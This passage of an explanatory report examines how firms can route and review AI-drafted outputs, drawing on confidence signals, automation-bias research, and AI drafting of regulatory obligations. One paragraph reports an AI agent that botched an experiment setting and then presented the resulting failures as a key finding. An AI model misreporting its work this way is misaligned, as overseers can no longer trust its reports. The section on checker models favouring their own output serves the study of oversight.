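Three studies compared these signals. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three small models on factual questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) covered several datasets, and the table includes one of them.

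| AUROC | *The First Token Knows* | *The Origins of Stochasticity* | Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 (first token of the answer) | 0.68 (whole answer) | Not in the comparison |
| Agreement across runs | 0.79 (by meaning) | 0.70 (semantic entropy) | 0.77 and 0.79 |

Stated confidence came last in two of the studies and first in the third. The third is the weakest evidence, because the two models made only 17 errors between them. On another dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, semantic entropy scored 0.46 and stated confidence 0.55, so neither was much use. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) included long answers from 12 models that handle both images and text. Comparing the meaning of repeated answers worked best on these, and stated confidence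 was close to chance. Complaint letters are also long answers, so the lender has reason to be wary of stated confidence, but it would have to test the signals on its own complaints.

A signal can rank cases well and still overstate the chance of success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting tasks on a computer's command line, and every model was overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. Asking the agents to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. The lender should therefore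 judge a score of "90% sure" by the share of past drafts with that score that were wrong.

The lender should also repeat the count whenever it changes the wording of the question that asks for confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using equivalent wording, the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. The same share of the lender's drafts would be 400 to 900 a year.

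### When repeated answers agree

An AI giving the same answer on repeated runs is a weaker sign of accuracy than it seems. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants from a graduate computing course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times on each of their assigned questions, which covered graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive but low, from 0.20 to 0.59. In 77% of the science results, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

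The models were old and the questions very hard, so the lender shouldn't expect half of its consistent drafts to be wrong. But a smaller test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a similar result, with 36% of its high-agreement science answers wrong. Ding also compared three signals on 50 science questions, and none was reliable enough to use alone.

Easy questions produce a different kind of error, in which a model gets a question wrong only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, but reached 100% when they were given several chances. Most of their mistakes were therefore inconsistent,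 so repeating or rewording the question could expose them. The researchers chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work.

Before the lender treats a correct draft as evidence that the model understands a type of complaint, it could change the names, dates and order of events in the complaint and run the model again. If the outcome changes even though the relevant facts haven't, a person should review the complaint.

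### Missing support in the source

When an output is based on documents, the lender can check each statement against them. Ordinary software can check whether every date and amount in a letter appears in the customer's account. A language model can check looser statements, such as "you were told about the fee in March", if it has the correspondence. If a statement is unsupported, the lender sends the draft to a reviewer with that statement marked.

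A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this check. Meyer and colleagues examined 100 claims from model-written biographies and found that the models' confidence was only modestly higher for claims the evidence supported than for claims it contradicted.

Checking each statement in a summary against the source catches invented claims but not omissions. The report could have supported every sentence in the insurer's summary of the payroll audit even though the summary left out the finding on page 61. To catch that omission, the insurer would have to list the report's findings and look for each one in the summary, though the person or system making the list could also miss it.

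### A second model as checker

A second model can check every draft, including those in the bands that no person reviews. Suppose it flags 70 of the 100 wrong drafts in the lender's two lower bands, along with 3% of the 7,900 correct ones. Reviewers then receive 307 more drafts, of which 23% are wrong. If they catch 60% of those errors, they correct 42 drafts, and the extra reviewing time costs about £2,800. That would restore most of the 60 corrections lost by reviewing only the high-risk band.

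The result depends on whether the checker detects what the first model missed. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models from Anthropic on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and chose the same wrong answer on 10, about twice as often as chance would predict. Some of those questions may have been faulty, but the lender still can't treat agreement between two companies' models as independent confirmation.

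A model that checks its own work may also favour it, a bias called self-preference. If a lender asked such a model to choose between the model's own draft and a reviewer's correction, it might choose the draft even if the correction was better.

The evidence for this bias is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that measurements can confuse bias with quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. However, according to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies found that the bias persists after allowing for quality and extends to models from the same family. *UDA* (2025) measured biases from −38% to +90% using other models as the standard, so some models underrated their own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), which used three models to grade responses on child safety, found no strong pattern of self-preference.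 A firm would need to test its own checker to know whether it has the bias and how strong that bias is.

Hiding which model wrote an answer may not stop a checker from favouring its own. *UDA* reports that large models favoured their own answers less when they could see the real names, while small models favoured theirs more. Checkers can also defer to authority or to what others seem to think, and *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites evidence that such biases are worse in stronger reasoning models. The lender can reduce these biases by using a checker from another developer, withholding the first model's confidence score and asking narrow questions. The answer to "Does the account show a missed payment in March?" is easier to verify than the answer to "Is this a good decision?"

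### How routing fails

Most of these signals miss a confident error. If the model misinterprets a fee rule, it may do so in every run, with high token probabilities and accurate facts from the account. The drafts then fall in the low-risk band. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a similar mistake in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which tested AI on the work of their research group, Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person reading only the finding would have had little reason to doubt it.

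Scores also become less reliable as circumstances change. Suppose the lender introduces a new loan and the error rate in the low-risk band rises from 0.5% to 5%, which increases the number of wrong drafts from 25 to 250 a year. The new rate is well above the break-even point, but the scores may look the same as before, so the drafts still skip review. Only fresh checks on that band would reveal the change, which is why firms sample unreviewed cases.

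An average error rate can hide a group for whom the score works badly. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 low-risk complaints come from customers who write in a second language, and 3% of the drafts for those complaints, or 15, are wrong. If the other 4,500 have 10 errors, the band's average is still 0.5%, but one tenth of the customers bear 60% of the errors. Because 3% is just below the break-even point, the cost calculation would not justify sending this group's complaints to a person even if the lender knew their error rate. A lender that wants to treat these customers fairly would need a lower threshold for them or a better model.

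Routing also changes the reviewers' work, because they now see 8 complaints a day instead of 40, all difficult for the software. If those complaints are also hard for people and the catch rate falls to 45%, reviewers will catch 135 errors instead of 180. They may also come to assume that a flagged draft is wrong. If the false correction rate rose from 0.5% to 5% while the catch rate stayed at 60%, reviewers would spoil 85 correct drafts a year and the net gain would fall from £84,900 to £39,000. New reviewers would also rarely see how the lender handles an ordinary complaint. Mixing some routine drafts into the queue, without marking which drafts the software flagged, would give them that experience and make it harder to guess from the routing whether a draft is wrong.

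## How well reviewers catch AI errors, and what helps

The example assumes that the lender's reviewers catch 60% of wrong drafts. In experiments, the catch rate depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people checked AI-suggested figures against tables from company reports. They corrected 82% of the wrong digits but only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about what to count.

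Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that these tests mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. So their results are better for comparing types of error and methods of review than for predicting what share of errors a particular firm's reviewers will catch.

### Early studies of automation

Research on automation bias began with aircraft and control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves its operators with two jobs that suit them badly. They have to monitor a system that rarely fails and take over in emergencies they have had little practice handling.

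In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce (omission errors) and followed its wrong instructions when fully reliable instruments contradicted them (commission errors). People without the aid did better at monitoring. The insurer's analyst could make an omission error by missing the finding on page 61 that the summary left out, or a commission error by accepting a false statement that page 61 would disprove.

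Medical researchers later found the same bias in diagnosis. Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

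Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, updates their earlier work to cover generative AI. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

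People did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The two sets of studies barely overlap, so the pattern seems to hold for both older and newer AI. The −0.35 figure is less certain than the other 2026 figure because only 171 of the effect sizes included a measure of the AI alone. The researchers also made only small checks of the agents' work.

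The 2024 average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as most reviewers do. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
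|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Reviewers would produce the hotel result if they caught 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly changed 20% of its correct answers. They would produce the bird result if they caught 80% of the errors and wrongly changed 6% of the correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

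The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI worsened performance when people chose between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a claim (*g* = −0.27). Performance improved when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could be due to chance (*g* = 0.19). A firm may therefore get more from a person who helps write a board paper than from one who approves it at the end.

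### Professionals overseeing a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would prevent discrimination. The experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

1. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a small loan to repay.
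2. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" version used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.
3. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants. Some had advice from the fair AI, some from the generic AI and some from neither. The researchers warned the second group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

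The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They tended to favour women and Germans without advice, but discriminated against women and Italians when advised by the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust or ignore a machine's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still swayed enough choices to reverse the direction of the gender bias, so a firm could not tell from the override rate alone whether its staff were thinking for themselves. The overrides did not improve the choices, since most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

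In the experiment reported in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants had only a few euros at stake and saw only six characteristics of each applicant. The experiment is still good evidence that a warning and the power to override the AI don't reliably stop discrimination. The paper recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that includes continuous monitoring of outcomes.

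It is also hard to prove that an AI has swayed a particular reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a system's provider and its user may disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair. Without an agreed right answer, expert testimony may be the only way to show automation bias.

### People checking AI-written text and figures

The experiment by Beck and colleagues resembles routine compliance work. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online in the US, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, with a suggested figure for every table. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, copying errors that language models had made on the same task.

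| Error in the suggestion | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Wrong digit | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the rules | 31% |

In another table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of answers were right. People found it much easier to tell whether a number matched the table than whether it was the right number to use. Specialists should do better on the rules, but a reviewer of a regulatory summary could have the same trouble with an accurate quotation from a rule that doesn't apply to the firm.

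*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

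If the whole drop came from the three flawed cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias. But every doctor had access to AI, so part of the drop may have come from lacking good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tested AI systems for weaknesses. They found more successful attacks with help from AI agents, but they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes.

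Court filings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. Anyone with access to a legal database could have looked these citations up. The number of filings can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations people removed before filing.

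### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring keeps a person's judgement close to the first answer they see. A complaint reviewer who would have awarded £400 unaided might settle on £250 after reading a draft that offers £200. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on AI advice when they had less time. People also favour evidence that fits what they already believe. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats this as an obstacle for anyone checking an AI that is usually right.

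Rare errors are harder to notice than common ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets in a task modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In recent experiments on AI review, errors are far more frequent than most firms would tolerate. The doctors' trial had errors in three of six cases, and Beck's participants saw them in four of the seven tables that counted towards their results. Only 4% of the lender's drafts are wrong, so its reviewers may miss a larger share of errors than the people in these experiments did.

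Time pressure makes people look for shortcuts. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. In Beck's experiment, people who took longer caught more errors but also made more false corrections.

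Reviewers can lose skill when the AI does the work. A study of 19 endoscopists in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall. Bauer argues that people lose the ability to override a system when it is good, because they seldom have to override it. The lender's reviewers could maintain their skill by deciding some complaints without a draft.

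A reviewer may also fear blame for overriding the model. If the insurer's analyst changes a correct "low" rating and delays a contract, the mistake is the analyst's alone, whereas approving a wrong rating repeats a mistake the model already made. The evidence that fear of blame influences reviewers is only indirect. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

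Fluent text can make weak reasoning look sound. Good writing used to be some evidence that the writer understood the subject, but a language model can write well whether or not it does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models were tested on part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments they wrote seemed legally valid at first, even to the jury, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

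### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested having people answer first in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with designs that made them wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so staff preference alone is a poor basis for choosing a review screen.

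People who make a decision before consulting AI can still benefit from it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. The exercise doesn't show whether making a ranking before using the chatbot helped, because all of the students did it.

This method takes time. The lender's reviewer could note an outcome and an amount before opening the draft, but the insurer's analyst can't realistically rate a supplier from a 90-page report before reading every summary. The analyst could instead check the report for the two or three most common weaknesses, such as leavers' access, before reading the summary.

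### Sources, explanations and confidence displays

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from a fictional model. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

When AI answers came with sources, people relied more on the right ones and less on the wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both, but people relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that reviewers should check explanations for inconsistencies.

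The meta-analyses seem to conflict on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the update found that people improved more with AI when it explained its answers. An explanation that persuades people to accept more of the AI's answers will raise their accuracy if the AI is usually right, but it can also lower the share of errors they catch, which is what matters when their job is to find errors.

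Links to sources also have limits. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked them, and a link can't show what a summary left out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore proposes showing reviewers both unsupported claims and omissions. Software could also check citations, but reviewers would have to deal with its false alarms. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, OpenAI's GPT-5 detected 84.4% of the errors. Its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, though newer models may do better.

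Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors in which a more elaborate display did help. As in the 2025 trial, three of six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

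The researchers averaged ratings from three models of different families to produce the traffic light, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a model's own confidence. The trial can't separate the traffic light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they sometimes make too. A green light on a shared error could make a reviewer less careful.

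### Training, accountability and second reviewers

The 20-hour course did not protect the doctors in the 2025 trial, although they might have done worse without it. More specific training has had mixed results. In a 2000 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, participants who were taught about automation bias made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias may therefore do little to help an analyst notice that an AI summary omits a finding.

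People who have seen an AI make mistakes may check its output more often. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked law students how often they verified AI output. Students who had come across several fabricated citations averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. These figures are self-reported, and careful students may find more fabrications because they check more. Still, a firm could reasonably train reviewers on errors from the system they will check.

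In another study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, people who knew they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Punishing people afterwards seems less effective, since the number of court filings with fabricated citations has kept rising despite sanctions. But more people now use AI to write filings, some of them without a lawyer, so the rate per AI-assisted filing could still have fallen.

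In the 2000 flight simulation, crews of two were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Giving two reviewers different work seems more promising than having both read the same AI summary. In the 2026 meta-analysis, dividing a task between a person and an AI was associated with better results, although the analysis can't show that the division caused them.

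### Rewarding disagreement

Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, and it made no difference. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%. A larger or more attainable one might have worked, though not for reviewers who didn't know the relevant rule.

Rewarding reviewers simply for disagreeing could do harm. Suppose the lender pays reviewers for each draft they change, which raises their catch rate from 60% to 70% but also raises their false correction rate from 0.5% to 2%. They would correct 40 more wrong drafts a year but spoil 144 more good ones, so customers would receive 312 wrong decisions instead of 208.

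For the same reason, firms should be careful about choosing sceptics as reviewers. In Beck's experiment, people with negative attitudes to AI were more accurate despite making more false corrections, but more than half of the AI suggestions that counted were wrong. At an error rate of 4%, the same suspicion could do more harm than good.

Half of Beck's participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work led them to miss more errors but also make fewer false corrections. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A clerk who must justify every refusal they change has a similar reason to accept the AI's decision, which is a serious problem if the missed errors are wrongful refusals.

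### Green's and Elish's objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests they can't, so the policies offer false assurance. An agency can respond to concerns about a flawed system by adding a reviewer, and so avoid deciding whether to use the system at all.

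In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote Green's warning that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They extend the criticism to companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does, and compare this to greenwashing.

Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency had to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the system went live. A firm could likewise ask for a measurement of the share of AI errors its reviewers catch before it accepts human review as a reason to approve an AI tool. Green's evidence is strongest against the claim that review guarantees accuracy. It does not show that every kind of review fails, since some designs did help people reject wrong advice.

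In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when blame for a failure falls on them, though they may have had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public discussion then focused on the pilots' mistakes.

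The insurer's analyst is in a similar position. The analyst's name is on the "low" rating, but other people chose the model, set the workload and decided what the renewal form would show. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of the same danger in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Holding individual managers accountable, as the UK's Senior Managers Regime does, can shift some of the blame to those who designed the process.

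### What review offers besides accuracy

Supporters of human review reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together* relates oversight to several kinds of fairness, including accountability, empathy and freedom from bias. A customer who loses a claim may want someone to explain the decision and take responsibility for it, even if a person would have decided the same way. This reply answers Elish's argument only if the person taking responsibility can change the decision.

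Review also lets customers contest a decision. A customer can tell a reviewer that a missed payment followed a hospital stay, and the reviewer can ask for a letter from the hospital. A system that uses only the account history would miss the hospital stay. The benefit comes from the new evidence, so review helps more when the customer takes part than when a clerk rereads the same file.

Local knowledge is another reason to involve people. The research institute HIIG studied lending and concluded that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases. A loan officer may know that a local factory has just closed, or that an applicant's odd-looking income is normal for a fishing business.

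Reviewers can overestimate what they know. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study believed they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, yet they overrode its advice partly to suit their own preferences. A firm can test a reviewer's claim to know better than the model by asking the reviewer to record the fact the model lacked, such as "the factory closed in March", so that a colleague can check it. A vague reason such as "not a good fit" could hide a bias.

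### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

A reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the model to improve its results. They need only correct more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones. As the model improves, however, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. With a catch rate of 60%, the reviewer can afford very few false corrections:

| Model's error rate | Highest false correction rate at which review does no harm |
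|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 correct outputs |
| 1% | 0.61%, or about 1 in 165 |
| 0.1% | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,665 |

Even this assumes that reviewers keep catching 60% of errors, but as models improve, errors become rarer and the remaining ones are probably harder to find. Reviewing every output will therefore tend to help less, and may make the results worse.

Reviewers of a very accurate model can do more good if they have information that it lacks. For example, they can open a document the system never received, speak to the customer or notice that the law changed last week. A firm could also require a specific reason for each change to the model's output, such as a page number or a new fact. With a weak model, this would discourage too many good corrections, but with a model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, it may prevent more harm than it causes. The requirement must not stop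 reviewers from changing decisions that the law says a person must be free to change.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting errors in outputs and taking over when a system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. People are still needed to take over even if the model outperforms them on ordinary cases. If a software update makes the lender's model reject every complaint about a new loan, a person who is much worse than the model at deciding typical complaints could still notice the pattern and stop the letters from going out.

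## Reviewing AI-drafted legal obligations and board papers

A reviewer of complaint decisions can compare each draft with one customer's account. A reviewer of an obligation register has to compare it with the law, which may run to hundreds of pages. Directors are even further from the evidence, because a board paper condenses the work of many teams into a few pages.

### From the legal text to the register

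Suppose the insurer's regulator publishes a 120-page rulebook on outsourcing, and one rule requires insurers to report a serious failure at a supplier within 72 hours of learning about it. A language model reads the rulebook and drafts the register. The duty goes through six steps, and an error can occur at any of them.

| Step | Typical error | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | The file is the consultation draft, which allowed five days. | Compare the version and start date with the regulator's website. |
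| Extracted obligation | The model misses the duty, reads "may" as "must" or cites a rule that doesn't exist. | A lawyer marks the duties in a sample of the source, and a reviewer opens every citation. |
| Decision on whether it applies | The model assigns the duty to the parent company, but the rule binds only the licensed insurer. | Compare the rule's definitions with a list of the group's companies and licences. |
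| Owner | The model names a procurement manager who left in March. | The named person confirms that they accept the duty and have the authority to carry it out. |
| Control | The model links the duty to a monthly supplier meeting. | Staff rehearse a supplier failure and time the report. |
| Register entry | The entry reads "report supplier failures", with no deadline. | Someone who did not draft the entry compares it with the source. |

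The version check has to come first because an analyst who compares the extracted duty with the consultation draft will find that they match, and the wrong deadline will pass every later check against that file. Tools that update themselves can also be briefly out of date. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system for financial institutions that took about 18 hours to add a new provision to its database.

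Mistaking a permission for a duty, or a duty for a permission, can do harm. If an insurer "may" report by telephone under the rulebook but "must" according to the register, staff will make calls that nobody requires. If the model reads "must" as "may", the register will show a duty as optional. Models seem to depend heavily on such words. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), most models judged over 90% of the items in one dataset to express an obligation when the wording included terms like "must", but fewer than half when it didn't. Models may therefore miss a duty that begins "the insurer is responsible for". The word "shall" doesn't always create a separate duty either. *EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what an annual report "shall include", which describes the report but does not itself require anyone to submit it.

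Exceptions cause trouble because they are often in another paragraph. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) used GPT-5 to turn the GDPR and the EU AI Act into software requirements. It missed 80 of 582 cross-references. One requirement was for the software to respect "the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4" without stating them, and it scored 1 out of 5 for correctness. On average, the requirements scored 3.7 for the GDPR and 3.5 for the AI Act, while the accompanying explanations scored 4.9 for clarity. A clear explanation is therefore weak evidence that the requirement is correct.

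A reviewer can work faster if the model quotes the source for each detail. *RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) asked models to give each detail, such as who must act, along with the passage that supports it. The reviewer still has to read the passage, because a model can give the right detail with the wrong quotation.

The prompt also affects how consistent the outputs are. In a test on EU battery rules, *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same moderately vague prompt several times, and about one output in four had a different structure. When the prompt was detailed, the outputs were consistent. The insurer could therefore specify the fields of a register entry in the prompt, including the deadline, the exceptions and the company that the duty applies to.

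### Why missing duties are the hardest errors to find

Checking what a model wrote doesn't reveal what it left out. If the model lists 44 of 50 legal duties, each with an accurate quotation, a reviewer can check all 44, find no errors and still not notice that six are missing.

Some systems make omissions more likely because they search for relevant passages and draft only from those. *CA-RAG* (2026) tested this method on data-sharing agreements. When drafting the section on transfers to third parties, a standard system often found the general policy on sharing data but left out safeguards such as an impact assessment. The duties in these agreements often depended on several sections of the policy, and a search for the most relevant text did not retrieve all of those sections.

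Asking a second model whether anything is missing doesn't help much. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered one fact in each of a set of accurate clinical notes, then tested whether eight designs of AI checker would rate the flawed note below the accurate one. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Rewording the question and taking a vote among several answers did not solve the problem.

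Listing the facts in the source first and then looking for each one in the note did help. This gives the checker something specific to find. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6% of accurate notes. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so an expert who knows what a document should contain may do better than software.

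The insurer can apply the same idea by having the model write a line for every paragraph of the rulebook, giving either the duty it contains or a reason why it contains none. Nair and Anish had GPT-5 write such a reason for each clause, but the clauses it rejected were dropped without anyone reviewing them. A lawyer could read the rejected paragraphs and the reasons much faster than the whole rulebook, and could catch duties the model missed.

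### Measuring what the model missed

To estimate how many duties the model missed, a lawyer takes 15 of the rulebook's 120 pages at random and marks every duty on them before seeing the model's list. The lawyer marks 50 duties, and the model has found 44 of them. The model's recall, the share of real duties it finds, is therefore 44 ÷ 50, or 88%, in that sample.

If the other pages are similar, the rulebook contains about 400 duties and the register is missing roughly 48 of them. Because the sample has only 50 duties, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 76% to 94%, so the number missing could be from about 20 to 95.

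The six missed duties are also worth reading. If five of them come from annexes, a lawyer should read every annex, which would probably recover more duties than checking another random sample. If one of them is the 72-hour report, the insurer may decide that 88% is unacceptable.

A model can reach perfect recall by listing almost everything. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025), small models found 100% of the correct items by extracting far too much. The insurer should also measure precision, the share of the model's entries that are real duties. Suppose the model lists 55 duties in the sample, including 11 that the lawyer did not mark. On a second look, the lawyer accepts 3 of these and rejects 8. Precision is then 47 ÷ 55, or 85%.

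The lawyer's list missed those three extra duties. The lawyer had found 44 of the model's 47 real duties, or 94%. If the lawyer and the model make mistakes independently, the estimated number of duties in the sample is 50 × 47 ÷ 44, or about 53.4. They found 53 between them, so almost none would remain. The real total is probably higher, because duties that are hard for the model to find are often hard for a lawyer too.

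### How accurate AI was in recent tests

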